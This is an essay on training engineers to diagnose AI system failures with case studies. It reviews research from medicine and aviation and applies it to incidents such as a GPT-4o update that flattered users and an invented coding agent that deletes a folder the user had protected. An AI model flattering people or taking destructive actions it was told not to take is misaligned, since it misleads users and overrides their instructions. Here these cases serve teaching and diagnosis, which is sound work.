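A case writer also chooses where the explanation ends. *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise by Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, argues that a serious accident requires several faults at once, each necessary but not enough alone. Complex systems always contain some faults, which people treat as minor because they have not yet combined into an accident. Cook concludes that naming one "root cause" is "fundamentally wrong" and that doing so reflects a social need to blame something specific.

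Investigators can stop at different places in the same history. Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011), in *The complexity of failure*, discuss an aircraft whose crew tried to take off from a closed runway in Taipei. A taxiway light had burnt out, and an investigator could stop there. Dekker and his colleagues ask why nobody had to maintain the light to international standards, and trace this to Taiwan's exclusion from the United Nations, whose aviation body sets the rules for airports. They also cite an analysis of US aviation accidents investigated between 1999 and 2006, in which 81% of the reports named people as the only cause. Woods and Cook (1999), in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*, argue that investigators often stop at "human error", and that stopping there ends the learning.

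*Perspectives on Human Error* (Woods and Cook) describes a case from 1796, when the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed an assistant whose observations did not match his own. Bessel, another astronomer, later studied the case and found systematic reasons for the imprecision. Maskelyne had treated the assistant as the cause, but the next assistant could have had the same trouble.

An investigator of the GPT-4o update could stop looking for a cause at the reward based on ratings, the lack of a test for flattery, the decision to launch despite the testers' doubts, or the importance given to how often users came back. Each would lead to a different fix. OpenAI named one cause within a day of starting the rollback, and it had reasons to be quick. *Cause is Something You Construct*, a chapter by Dekker, lists some of the usual ones: not knowing is frightening, people want to start on countermeasures,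 and some want someone to punish. Even the much longer newspaper account names a single "culprit", too much weight on the exchanges that users liked.

The critique is persuasive about accidents as a whole, but it can be taken too far, because whether a failure has one cause depends partly on the question being asked. The deletion bug is a good answer to why a Claude Code session became forgetful after 26 March, and an engineer can confirm it by running the same session with and without the faulty code. An explanation of why customers had forgetful sessions for two weeks also has to include the reviews and automated tests that missed the bug. Investigators choose which question to ask and how far to pursue it, but their choice doesn't affect whether removing the faulty code makes the session remember again. The critique is also based mainly on argument and accident histories, and includes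 no comparison of learners who studied one-cause cases with learners who studied fuller ones.

Trainers therefore need to ask a precise question. "What caused the incident?" leads learners to guess how far back the author traced the causes. A more specific question, such as "Which change made these sessions forgetful, and what allowed it to reach customers?", can have a reference diagnosis, which is the agreed answer used to score trainees. That answer can include several causes.

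Fuller cases can be too hard for beginners. In a 1997 workshop report, Cook, Woods and Miller called simple accounts that point to one person or one cause "first stories", and deeper accounts "second stories". Woods and Cook (1999), in *Characteristics of Patient Safety*, accept that second stories are "more complex and difficult to understand". Beginners who do not yet know what a normal trace looks like cannot tell a useful clue from a routine warning, and may spend an afternoon on 400 error messages without learning anything about diagnosis. Cognitive load theory, which concerns the limits of working memory, also predicts that beginners learn less when they have to handle too much at once. A short case with only the relevant clues can therefore be a good first case, but it is a problem if learners never move on to fuller ones.

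### Shortening a case with less damage

One compromise is to cut the volume of evidence but keep its order. The trainer releases the evidence in stages, and learners write down their conclusions before they see the next stage. Medical cases often work this way. The Claude Code incident could work like this:

| Stage | What learners receive | What they write down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complaints from early March, and complaints from an ordinary month | Whether anything is wrong, and how sure they are |
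| 2 | A list of recent changes, and the theory about hidden reasoning | The likely causes, and a check that would separate them |
| 3 | News that the default went back up on 7 April, though some sessions are still forgetful | Whether their first explanation was wrong or incomplete |
| 4 | News that engineers could not at first reproduce the forgetfulness, and that two unrelated experiments were running | How the engineers' sessions might differ from the customers' |
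| 5 | The deletion bug, which starts once a session has been idle for over an hour, and its repair on 10 April; then a new drop in quality after 16 April | Whether the old fault has come back, and how to find out |

The first stage includes an ordinary month because Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A trainer without the company's records would have to invent those complaints and should say so. In the fourth stage, learners can work out that an unrelated experiment might hide a bug from the people looking for it, as happened here. In the fifth, a good answer would be to remove the new instructions one at a time and measure the results. Anthropic did this with a broader set of tests than before, and one test showed a 3% drop.

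The written answers also give some protection against hindsight bias, because a learner who later believes they knew the right cause all along can see that they gave it only a 20% probability at stage 2.

When a case is presented in fixed stages, the trainer decides what evidence comes next, so learners practise interpreting evidence but not choosing it. To let learners practise choosing as well, a trainer can hold back the whole record and hand out items only on request. Someone who asks for the system prompt from 15 April gets it, and someone who asks for a log that nobody kept is told that it doesn't exist. This takes far more preparation and requires access to the original material, so it suits a company's own incidents better than public ones.

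False leads need as much detail as the real cause. If the real cause gets a page of log entries and a false lead gets one line, learners can find the answer by looking for the longest passage. It also helps to include a few cases where the investigation found nothing wrong, so that learners do not assume every complaint means a fault.

A trainer can adapt Fischhoff's design to check a draft. The trainer gives the case, without its ending, to several colleagues who do not know the cause and asks which facts seem relevant. If they all pick the decisive clue immediately, the case probably leaves out too much irrelevant detail. The trainer can also give some colleagues the true ending and others a false one. If both groups find their ending equally convincing, the case lacks the evidence to tell the two apart.

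Case writers can learn some of these skills too. *Incident Analysis Training and Coaching* describes a course from Adaptive Capacity Labs, which trains incident analysts in the software industry. Participants analyse incidents under supervision and learn to describe each event "as it unfolded", using sources such as chat transcripts and interviews. The company quotes a participant who now sees incidents differently, but gives no measurements of whether participants got better at finding causes.

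Trainers can restore detail as learners improve. Learners might begin with a worked case that has five pieces of evidence and one cause, then diagnose a case with some irrelevant evidence and a false lead, and later one with two causes and most of the original record. Each case should be a different incident, because a learner who has read the short version of the GPT-4o update already knows the answer. A longer version can show them how hard the diagnosis was, but it cannot test whether they would have made it. Famous incidents have the same problem, since many engineers already know how they ended. A trainer can disguise an incident by changing the company, the product and the symptoms, but has to check that the evidence still points to the same cause.

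## Studying solved cases: explanation, error and reflection

A worked case deliberately includes the answer. Someone who studies the refund chatbot in this form reads which replays the engineers ran, what each replay ruled out, and that the search step had started to pick a page meant for another country. Research on learning mostly suggests that beginners learn better from studying a solution like this than from trying to diagnose the trace themselves, even though nobody supplies the solution in a real incident. How much they learn still depends a lot on what they do with it.

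### Why beginners start with solved problems

An engineer new to language models who opens the chatbot's trace has to remember what a system prompt is, keep seven possible causes in mind, work out how to run a replay, and decide what to try next. Holding all this in working memory leaves them little attention for noticing why one check was more useful than another.

Experiments in the 1980s found that beginners in mathematics at first learned more by studying solved problems than by solving problems themselves, which psychologists call the worked-example effect. Renkl (2023), in *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content*, gives the usual explanation. People who are new to a rule do not understand it well enough to use it, so they copy the solution of an earlier problem and change the numbers. They may get the right answer without knowing why the method works. If they study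 solved problems first, they can understand the rule before they have to apply it.

Mathematics problems of this kind have a procedure that always leads to the answer, whereas diagnosis relies on rules of thumb. "Change one thing and keep the rest the same" is a good rule, but it can mislead an engineer when two causes combine, as with the expired refund page and the new model version. Worked examples can also teach skills that rely on rules of thumb, and Renkl includes medical diagnosis among them. Most of the lessons researchers have tested were only a first step towards skills that take much longer to develop.

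Such cases also present learners with two subjects, the skill being taught and the background needed to follow the example. In one of Renkl's examples, student teachers watch a video of a lesson on blood circulation to learn how to spot a teacher responding to a pupil's misconception. A student who cannot follow the biology will not notice the misconception. In the chatbot case, the skill is narrowing down a cause, and the background is how retrieval, prompts and serving software fit together. A security analyst may need an hour on the background before the case is useful. After that, the trainer's questions should stay on the skill, because in experiments Renkl cites, questions about the background subject made people learn less of the skill. For example, "Why did this replay rule out the model as the cause?" is a better question than "What is the shop's policy on holiday returns?"

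Medical teachers describe what builds up in a learner's memory as illness scripts. Each script links the circumstances in which a disease tends to arise, the fault in the body, and the signs and course that follow. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) describes a young woman who clutches the left side of her head and says that the headache started slowly. Her doctor thinks of migraine at once, and expects severe, throbbing pain and sensitivity to light. If she also has a fever, the pattern no longer fits, and the doctor starts to consider a brain abscess. According to *Thirty years of illness scripts* (Custers, 2015), the idea reached medicine through early attempts to build diagnostic systems in artificial intelligence.

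An experienced engineer might have a similar pattern for a cut-off input. The fault tends to occur after a change to the serving software or when conversations get long. A length limit drops the end of the text, so the model misses the most recent material but still answers short questions well. If short questions fail too, the engineer should suspect something else.

Lubarsky and colleagues argue that expert doctors stand out for the content and organisation of this knowledge rather than for better general problem-solving. If that is right, practice should help mainly with the faults a person has practised. An engineer who has learned to recognise cut-off inputs would have no obvious advantage in recognising poisoned training data.

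Worked cases may become less useful as people improve. Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, explains that support which saves beginners effort can stop helping, or even harm, people who already have the knowledge. The usual explanation is that they have to read through a solution they do not need. The effect depends on knowledge of the particular subject, so a security responder with twenty years' experience may still be a beginner at telling a retrieval fault from a model update.

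It is also doubtful whether this reversal happens in diagnosis. Montpetit-Tourangeau, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, cite research on legal and clinical cases in which advanced learners gained as much from worked examples as novices did, possibly because such skills take longer to master. In their own experiment, 61 physiotherapy students studied three worked examples of how to choose an electrical treatment for patients with weak muscles or difficulty moving. After each example, some studied a finished diagram of how the concepts connect, while others filled in the gaps in an unfinished one. Among both novices and more advanced students, those who filled in the gaps did better on new problems, including ones that needed a different kind of solution. An earlier experiment by the same team, with a single session, found no difference. The students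 were choosing treatments rather than looking for causes, but a trainer could easily use the same method by leaving blanks in the engineers' reasoning for trainees to fill in.

### Explaining a case before seeing the answer

To make learners work on a case, instructors can have them fill in a diagram or explain the case to themselves, saying how each symptom might have come about and how it fits with the rest. Renkl notes that many learners explain cases to themselves only when prompted. In earlier experiments by Chamberland's group at a Canadian medical school, students who explained cases aloud while solving them made better diagnoses a week later than students who solved the same cases without explaining them, but only on topics they knew less well.

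In *Does providing the correct diagnosis as feedback after self-explanation improve medical students*, Chamberland, Setrakian and colleagues (2019) then tested whether it helps to learn the answer after explaining a case. Their 94 third-year students worked through four cases of jaundice, a yellowing of the skin with many possible causes. For each case, they had eight minutes to explain it aloud and two minutes to write down a diagnosis, two arguments for it and two alternatives. One group learned the correct diagnosis after each case and another learned all four at the end, and both had time to review their reasoning. The control group never learned the diagnoses and did word puzzles instead, so that everyone spent the same time.

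A week later, the students diagnosed new cases in silence. Four cases tested near transfer by presenting the practised diagnoses in different patients, and four tested far transfer by presenting other causes of jaundice. The table gives the average scores for naming the correct diagnosis.

| When students learned the diagnoses | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| After each case | 90.7% | 49.6% |
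| After all four cases | 89.9% | 48.8% |
| Never | 82.0% | 53.9% |

Learning the answers raised scores by eight or nine points on near transfer but didn't raise them on far transfer. The evidence for the near-transfer gain is weak. Only the group that learned each answer immediately did significantly better than the control group, and Chamberland and colleagues acknowledge that this difference would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. When they scored the arguments and alternatives together with the diagnosis, the three groups did about equally well on near transfer too. Perhaps the answers mainly helped students put the right name to a familiar set of signs.

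All three groups explained their cases aloud, so the experiment measures what the answer adds to explaining, not the value of explaining itself. The drop from about 90% to 50% doesn't measure how much skill failed to carry over, because the unpractised diseases may have been harder to recognise. The far-transfer cases were also fairly close to the practised ones. For example, a stone in the bile duct and a cancer of the pancreas can both cause jaundice by blocking the flow of bile. An engineer who has studied failures caused by cut-off inputs would have to transfer that skill much further to diagnose one caused by a badly chosen reward signal.

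An earlier experiment by Chamberland's group had better results on far transfer. Students explained a case and then listened to a recording of a junior doctor reasoning through it. The recordings left out the doctor's final diagnosis, arguments and alternatives, so students heard only how the doctor made sense of the evidence. When given prompts to help them use the recordings, students improved on both practised and unpractised diagnoses. Chamberland and colleagues suggest that hearing the reasoning may help more than learning the answer, but they call this conjecture because they did not compare the two directly. A company could test this cheaply by recording an engineer thinking aloud while reading a trace for the first time.

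People who remember a case better don't necessarily make better use of it. In *Learning strategy impacts medical diagnostic reasoning in early learners*, Sheldon, Fan and colleagues (2023) taught undergraduates without medical training simplified descriptions of four psychiatric disorders and gave them 12 practice cases with the correct diagnoses. After each case, one group typed everything they could remember and the other reread it. The analysis covered 55 students.

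Every test case supported two disorders equally well. The signs of one disorder were worded as they had been in a practice case, while those of the other were in new words. Students who weighed all the signs equally would have given each disorder a 50% chance. On average, students gave 53.4% to the disorder with the familiar wording and 42.7% to the other. The gap was about six points wider among those who had typed from memory.

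Sheldon and colleagues treat this as better transfer because the students drew more on past cases. But both disorders were equally good answers, so the score does not measure diagnostic accuracy. The researchers also suggest that strong memories of old cases could make people overlook new signs. Similarly, an engineer who has gone over the case of the deleted customer database many times might blame excessive access for the next incident simply because the log messages look familiar.

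### Cases that contain a mistake

Real investigations include mistakes and incomplete first explanations, such as OpenAI's first account of why a GPT-4o update flattered users. A trainer writing a worked case from such an incident can show only the reasoning that held up, or can include the mistakes for learners to study.

In *Fostering diagnostic knowledge through computer-supported, case-based worked examples*, Kopp, Stark and Fischer (2008) had 153 medical students study solved cases of high blood pressure on a computer. Some students saw correct reasoning and others saw reasoning with errors. Within each group, some received detailed feedback and others learned only the correct result. Students who saw errors and received detailed feedback gained the most diagnostic knowledge.

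The researchers also compared 52 of their participants with 145 students who had not taken part, using a regular multiple-choice exam, and concluded that the benefit had lasted. The comparison is valuable because most experiments on worked cases don't include people who did not study them. But the 145 students had not been randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the participants in other ways.

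Kopp (2009), in *Case-based learning with worked examples fosters medical students` diagnostic competence*, reports a second experiment, in which 124 students studied six cases of an overactive thyroid. Errors with detailed feedback again worked best. Errors followed by only the correct result set students back, at least in knowing how to proceed and why. The correct result alone doesn't show students where the reasoning went wrong.

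Suppose a worked case shows an engineer blaming the new model version for wrong refunds because the refunds began the day that version arrived. The feedback "Incorrect, the cause was the help page" gives learners nothing they can use again. It would be more helpful to explain that the help page changed on the same day, and that the engineer could have tested which change was responsible by running Monday's saved input on the old version.

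Other results suggest that including errors in worked examples brings only a modest benefit. In an experiment with 61 medical students, Kopp, Stark and colleagues (2009), in *Self-Regulated Learning with Case-Based Worked Examples*, found no significant advantage for cases with errors. Students found these cases more demanding and felt they had learned less from them. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or with problem-solving. The average gain was 0.136 standard deviations, which would move a typical learner from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The gain was larger when learners received an explanation of the error or prompts to explain it themselves.

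Prompts can also make learning worse. In *Fostering medical students' clinical reasoning by learning from errors*, Klein, Otto and colleagues gave all their students cases with errors. Some answered multiple-choice questions as they read, some answered open questions, and some just studied the cases. All three groups improved, but the students without questions did best. The questions added mental effort that did not help students learn, and they hindered students who had little confidence in their abilities. Heitzmann, who ran similar experiments in three fields, found that prompts to explain errors harmed learning in nursing and teacher education and made no difference in medicine.

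It is unclear exactly why explaining helped Chamberland's students and not Klein's. One plausible reason is that Chamberland's students had only the patient's case to think about, whereas Klein's had to follow a solution, find the mistake in it and answer questions about it all at once. For beginners, it is probably safer for the trainer to explain the mistake. But this also carries a risk, because Chamberland and colleagues describe an experiment in which ready-made explanations reduced learning, apparently because students stopped producing their own. A trainer could reduce both risks by keeping to one mistake per case and explaining it only after learners have had a short time to look for it.

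### Whether a costly failure teaches more

Public collections of AI incidents favor cases that caused harm, and trainers may be tempted to choose the worst cases because people will remember them. In medicine, many residents (doctors in specialist training) told van Sassen's group in the Netherlands that they remembered a case better if it involved a diagnostic error, and better still if the patient had made a claim against the doctor.

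van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Using clinical cases with diagnostic errors and malpractice claims*, tested whether such cases also lead to better diagnoses. They took real cases from the files of the largest Dutch liability insurer and chose two for each of six diagnoses, including stroke, a detached retina and a blood clot in the leg. They wrote each case in three versions:

- a neutral version without a mistake by the doctor
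- an error version, in which the doctor makes a mistake and the patient suffers the consequences
- a malpractice version, which adds that the patient made a claim and received compensation

All three versions had the same clinical facts. The researchers added general medical information to the shorter ones to make all three the same length.

Each participant solved six cases, all in the same version, and eventually learned the correct diagnosis of each. One to two weeks later they solved six new cases with the same diagnoses, mixed with four others to hide the connection. The new cases mentioned no errors or claims until participants had answered. Of the 184 people who received the questionnaires, 88 completed both sessions (59 residents in general practice and 29 supervisors). The supervisors had been general practitioners for 24 years on average. Two senior doctors scored the answers from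 0 to 1.

| Average score on the new cases | Neutral (39 people) | Error (19 people) | Malpractice (30 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable diagnosis | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| List of possible diagnoses | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Next step | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Average anxiety was low before and after the first session in every group, so the unhappy endings do not seem to have distressed people much. Confidence averaged about 55% in all three groups and was not significantly related to whether the diagnosis was right. Six weeks later, the 42 people who answered a final questionnaire were about equally satisfied with the exercise, whichever version they had read.

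The experiment cannot show that studying the cases helped anyone, because every group studied them. People who had spent the first session on something else might also have scored about 0.4.

It does not rule out a difference between the versions either. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.19 for the advantage of error cases over neutral ones, and a gain of 0.19 on a score of 0.39 would be well worth having. For malpractice cases the interval is only about −0.06 to 0.10. Both intervals should be wider, because van Sassen and colleagues assigned whole study groups, not individuals, to each version. The error group also contained only Rotterdam residents, while the other two included supervisors and residents from Amsterdam.

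*Do malpractice claim clinical case vignettes enhance diagnostic accuracy and acceptance* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2023), by the same group, is a cleaner test of the effect of mentioning a malpractice claim. In the experiment, 81 first-year residents read four cases with errors, two of which ended with a sentence about a claim. On new cases a week later, the residents scored 0.52 for diagnoses they had seen with a claim and 0.57 for those they had seen without one, a difference that was not significant. Each resident saw both kinds of ending, so differences in ability between people matter less. But all four cases contained errors, and a single sentence about money adds only a little drama.

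Vivid presentation may not add much either. Renkl describes an experiment that taught students to argue both sides of a question. Video examples taught them no more than written ones and took longer. Dramatising an AI incident on film is therefore probably not the best use of a trainer's time.

### Reflection and recall in the flight simulator

In one experiment, aviation researchers compared disasters with good outcomes more directly and also varied what people did with each case. They gave participants a short course on visual flight, in which pilots steer by what they can see and need to stay out of bad weather. Everyone received a summary of the legal requirements and watched a short video. Half then read cases in which an aircraft met worsening weather and crashed, while the other half read cases in which the pilot coped and landed safely. After each case, half the participants did an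 exercise in reflective thinking and the other half only recalled the details.

All of them then flew a simulated flight into worsening weather. Those who had reflected made more appropriate and more timely decisions than those who had recalled the details, whether or not the cases had ended in a crash. If this holds for AI failures, trainees could learn as much from the many faults that companies catch in testing as from those that reach the news.

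In a related experiment, participants read an accident report and flew a simulated search a week later. The accident was caused either by flying too low, which was relevant to the search, or by an engine failure, which was not. Some participants thought about the details of the report, while others imagined that they were the pilot and wrote down what they might have noticed, what they decided, and what else they could have done. Imagining being the pilot led participants to stay higher above the ground during the search, but only if their report was about low flying. It did not help them remember more of the report, so a quiz on the details of the incident would not have shown the benefit.

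Both results are encouraging, but neither task required much diagnosis. Someone who reads about a crash caused by low flying and then flies higher has become more careful in one respect, as has an engineer who reads about the deleted database and then adds an approval step. That is useful for a safety course, but the engineer may be no better at working out why the next agent failed.

Winter's experiment in *Pilot decision-making in irreversible emergencies* involved an actual fault, though an obvious one. Winter divided members of a university's professional pilot programme into a control group and a group that learned from selected case studies. In the simulator, the engine failed in very poor visibility. The aircraft had a parachute that could lower the whole airframe, and a panel of experts had judged deploying it the best course. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly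 they responded, and only 9 of the 21 participants deployed the parachute. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a fairly large benefit. Response time is also a poor measure of diagnosis, because someone may respond quickly after settling on the wrong cause.

Working pilots say that past cases help them. O'Hare and Wiggins (2004), in *Remembrance of cases past*, surveyed pilots online about critical events in flight. More than half of the 1,081 respondents could describe an earlier case they had used during such an event, most often one involving weather or equipment failure. The cases helped them more with understanding the situation than with choosing between options, which is encouraging for diagnosis. Older and more experienced pilots used cases more.

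The survey shows that pilots believe they use cases in this way. It cannot show how often a remembered case led a pilot to misread a situation, because pilots may not have noticed the mistake or may not want to report it, and those who died as a result could not be surveyed. Hindsight can also make an old case seem more relevant than it did at the time. Experienced pilots have more cases to remember, so the link with experience is not evidence that reading about other people's accidents would make a novice respond like a veteran.

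### What to ask of a learner

These findings suggest a first session on the refund chatbot that begins, for learners new to such systems, with an explanation of the parts. Learners would then read the worked case, stopping at the result of each replay to say in their own words what it rules out before they see what the engineers concluded. At the end, they would imagine being the person on duty that Monday and note what they would have seen first and what else it could have meant. In the next case, the trainer could leave out some of the engineers' steps for learners to fill in.

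No one in these experiments diagnosed an AI system, and nobody has tested this combination. The evidence on how to use cases is better than the evidence on whether to use them. A trainer who has already decided on an hour of case study has fairly good reason to spend part of it on explanation and reflection instead of a second reading. There is much less reason to think that the hour would do more good than one spent repairing faults in a practice system under supervision, because these researchers did not compare the two.

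Trainers should choose cases more for their causes than for how badly they ended. Cases drawn from malpractice claims and crashes brought no clear advantage, and learning the answers helped Chamberland's students only on diagnoses they had already seen. A company with time for ten cases would therefore do well to cover the ten causes its engineers are most likely to face, using the incidents with the best logs, even if several harmed nobody.

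## Comparing and varying cases so that the skill carries over

An engineer who has studied the refund chatbot knows that a length limit can cut a passage out of a model's input. A year later, the engineer is asked why a hospital program that summarises patients' notes left out an allergy. The cause is the same, but nothing about a shop or a refund is there as a reminder of the chatbot. Experiments on reasoning suggest that most people in this position would not think of the earlier case, even if they remembered it well. Trainers can make learners more likely to think of it by having them compare cases instead of studying them one at a time, and by varying the practice that follows.

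### Why a single case rarely comes to mind

Much of the evidence comes from one puzzle, in which a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only there.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story with the same solution as the tumour puzzle. A general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads would blow up any large force, so the general splits the army into small groups that take different roads and arrive together. In one experiment, students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly to test their recall, and then tried the puzzle. The figure for students without a story comes from a separate experiment.

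| What students had | Solved the puzzle |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% (4 of 50) |
| The story, but no hint to use it | 20% (3 of 15) |
| The story, and a hint that one of the stories might help | 92% (11 of 12) |

Two of the three who succeeded without a hint gave only part of the solution and said they had not considered the stories, so perhaps only one student in 15 made the connection. Yet the two groups had recalled the fortress story equally well. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus describe this as a failure to access the story in memory rather than a failure to store it. The groups were small, but when Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, students without a hint again did no better than students who had never read the story.

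In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, some students worked on the puzzle for ten minutes, read and recalled the fortress story, and went back to the puzzle. Only 35% then solved it without a hint, about the same as among students who had read the story first. Engineers who search old incident reports during an outage may likewise read the relevant one without noticing that it applies.

People are much better at applying a known solution to a new case when the cases look similar. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, distinguish structural features, which affect what solutions would work, from surface features, which do not. They tested students who had read the tumour puzzle and its solution in a psychology textbook three to seven days earlier. The students had to mend the filament of a sealed light bulb with a laser, when a strong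 beam would break the glass and a weak one would do nothing. Without any hint, 81% of the 21 students thought of using several weak lasers, compared with 10% of students whose textbook had left the puzzle out. A laser resembles the ray in the tumour puzzle far more than an army does, which was probably enough to remind students of the solution.

In an AI incident, the surface features include the company, the product, the people harmed and the wording of the error messages. The structure is what information reached the model, what changed, and which part of the system passed on the mistake. Surface features can also mislead, as when the undergraduates in Sheldon's experiment leaned towards the disorder whose signs had familiar wording.

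A remembered case can also narrow the search. Students whom Gick and Holyoak told to use the fortress story proposed 1.17 other solutions on average, compared with 2.12 for students without a story. This does little harm if the story fits. But in an experiment where students first had to solve the general's problem themselves, 24 of the 45 suggested sending small groups one after another down the same road. Ten of those 24 then suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, which fails because the healthy tissue receives the same total dose as the tumour. Only 3 of the other 21 suggested this.

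### What comparison adds

In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tested whether stating the lesson at the end of a story helps students apply it to a new problem. A sentence or diagram giving the general principle helped little when students had one story, but a good deal when they had two. Students who described how two stories were alike often worked out the common pattern themselves, and the better they described it, the more likely they were to solve the tumour puzzle.

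Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether comparing two stories helps more than just reading them. Their second story was about a fire chief who has a circle of people throw buckets of water on a blaze at the same time. Of the students who read both stories and wrote down the similarities, 47% solved the puzzle without a hint, compared with 16% of those who read and summarised both but did not compare them. Each group had only 19 students.

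The gain nearly disappeared in the next experiment, in which students spent half an hour on a questionnaire for an unrelated study before they saw the puzzle. Without a hint, 11% of those who had compared stories solved it, as did 10% of those who had not. Waiting a week made the results only slightly worse, so Catrambone and Holyoak attribute the drop more to the change of setting than to the passing of time. This matters for training because people in a workshop have several cues that the next exercise is related to the last one, and they don't have those cues on an ordinary day at work.

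Part of the problem was that students compared the wrong things. When asked for similarities, they mentioned themes such as a hero who saves the day. So the researchers asked specific questions about the goal, the obstacle and the method in each story, and showed students model answers. They also added a third example, about an aquarium, and changed the wording of the puzzle to mention rays reaching the tumour "all at once". A week later, 17 of 23 students (74%) solved the puzzle without a hint. In the earlier experiments, only 7% and 23% of students who had compared two stories solved it without a hint after a week.

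That is a large improvement, but it is hard to say what produced it, because the experiment had no group without the new questions or the extra example, and the rewording mattered a lot. In a version with a shorter delay, students who had the pointed questions and the aquarium problem solved the reworded puzzle 53% of the time and the original only 18% of the time. Real incidents won't be reworded to resemble the training. Still, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison during learning the best-established way to get people to transfer what two cases have in common.

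### Two pairs of AI failures

A trainer teaching diagnosis needs two kinds of paired cases. In the first, the failures look alike but have different causes, so learners find out which evidence separates the causes. In the second, the failures look different but have the same cause, so learners get better at recognising it in a new product. The four cases here are invented.

| System | What people noticed | What the evidence shows | Cause |
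|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop's chatbot | It quotes last year's delivery charge | The help page gives the new charge, but the passage that reached the model gives the old one | Nobody rebuilt the search index after the page changed |
| Furniture shop's chatbot | It quotes last year's delivery charge | The passage that reached the model gives the new charge; without a sample answer in the system prompt, the chatbot gets it right | The sample answer still contains the old charge |
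| Hospital's summariser | It leaves out a penicillin allergy | The application sent the allergy, but the text that reached the model stops before it; short records come out right | A length limit removes the end of the record |
| Coding agent | It deletes a folder that the user told it to leave alone | The user's first message protects the folder, but that message was missing from the model's input at the time; short sessions go well | A length limit removes the oldest messages |

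A learner should take from the two chatbots the same first check as in the refund case, which is to read the passage that reached the model. Here, that check distinguishes an outdated index from an outdated sample answer. Useful questions are "Where do the two traces first differ?" and "Which single piece of evidence would have told you which shop you were looking at?" Real incidents offer such pairs too. In the Claude Code episode, the lower reasoning default and the deletion bug each led users to complain that the agent had got worse.

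The learner should use the summariser and coding agent cases to write a description of the cause that would fit either product, with a sign to look for and a way to confirm it. One version might be: "The input was too long, so the software removed text that the model needed. Suspect this when only long inputs fail. Compare the text that the application sent with the text that the model received, then try a shorter input." Giving the pattern a short name, such as "lost input", should make it easier to recall. The questions given to learners have to be about the mechanism, such as "What did the model need, and where did it last appear?" Otherwise, learners may write that both companies should have tested more, which is true of nearly every incident and so doesn't help them diagnose a particular one.

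A week later, the trainer can add another case of lost input, such as a meeting assistant that omits decisions from the last ten minutes of a meeting, to a batch of unrelated faults. Seeing whether trainees think of the summariser is a better test than asking them a question at the end of the lesson.

Comparing cases in this way should improve near transfer. The tumour experiments don't suggest that it would help with causes outside the course, such as poisoned training data. The tumour puzzle is also solved once a person thinks of the converging rays, whereas an engineer who thinks of lost input still has to check whether it caused the failure.

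### Varied practice in flight simulators

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies far more than engineers rehearse AI failures, but usually in a predictable form. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a study in which Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented just as they had practised them, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in different circumstances. Geven attributes this to routine drills, which don't give pilots practice in recognising an emergency because they know what is coming.

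This resembles the failure with the fortress story, except that these were professionals with years of practice in the procedures they needed. The experiment didn't train anyone, so it doesn't show that other training would have helped them more.

In an experiment at Delft University of Technology, airline pilots had half an hour of either predictable or varied flight practice (van Oorschot, 2017, *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*). The published analysis covers 20 pilots, ten in each group, who flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft that few of them knew well.

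Over 14 short runs, both groups practised the same faults: an engine failure on take-off, an engine failure on approach, and a rudder failure on approach. The instructors told the predictable group beforehand what would fail and how to respond, then repeated each kind of run several times in a row. They told the varied group only that something would go wrong, and explained each fault after the pilots had met it once. This group also switched between faults, with the side of the failure, the wind and the visibility changing from run to run.

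The main test combined familiar faults in a new way. During take-off the right engine gradually lost more than half its thrust, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. With both faults, the stronger engine pulls the aircraft into a turn and a roll, and below about 80 knots the other controls can't hold it straight. The pilots therefore had to land at a higher speed or with very little power, which nobody had taught them to do.

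| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final stage in which pilots set the engines unequally to steady the aircraft | 46% | 18% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22 seconds | 21 seconds |

Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air, and three of them made it worse by adding power. The varied group also rated the events as easier to understand, but they did not name the engine failure any sooner. They named the rudder failure in 11 seconds on average, against 24 for the predictable group, but only 12 of the 20 pilots named it at all and the difference was not significant. So the experiment is much stronger evidence that variety helps people manage a fault than that it helps them identify one.

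The other test used a fault unrelated to the practice, in which the speed indicator falsely showed a steady fall in speed. Pilots who had varied practice identified the fault after 118 seconds on average and the others after 136, a difference that could easily be chance. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 15 seconds slower to 51 seconds faster with varied practice, so the result is compatible with no benefit and with a substantial one. *Startle and Surprise Intervention Training*, a later study from Delft, cautiously concludes that variety helps with surprises related to the training and that methods for unrelated ones still need to be investigated.

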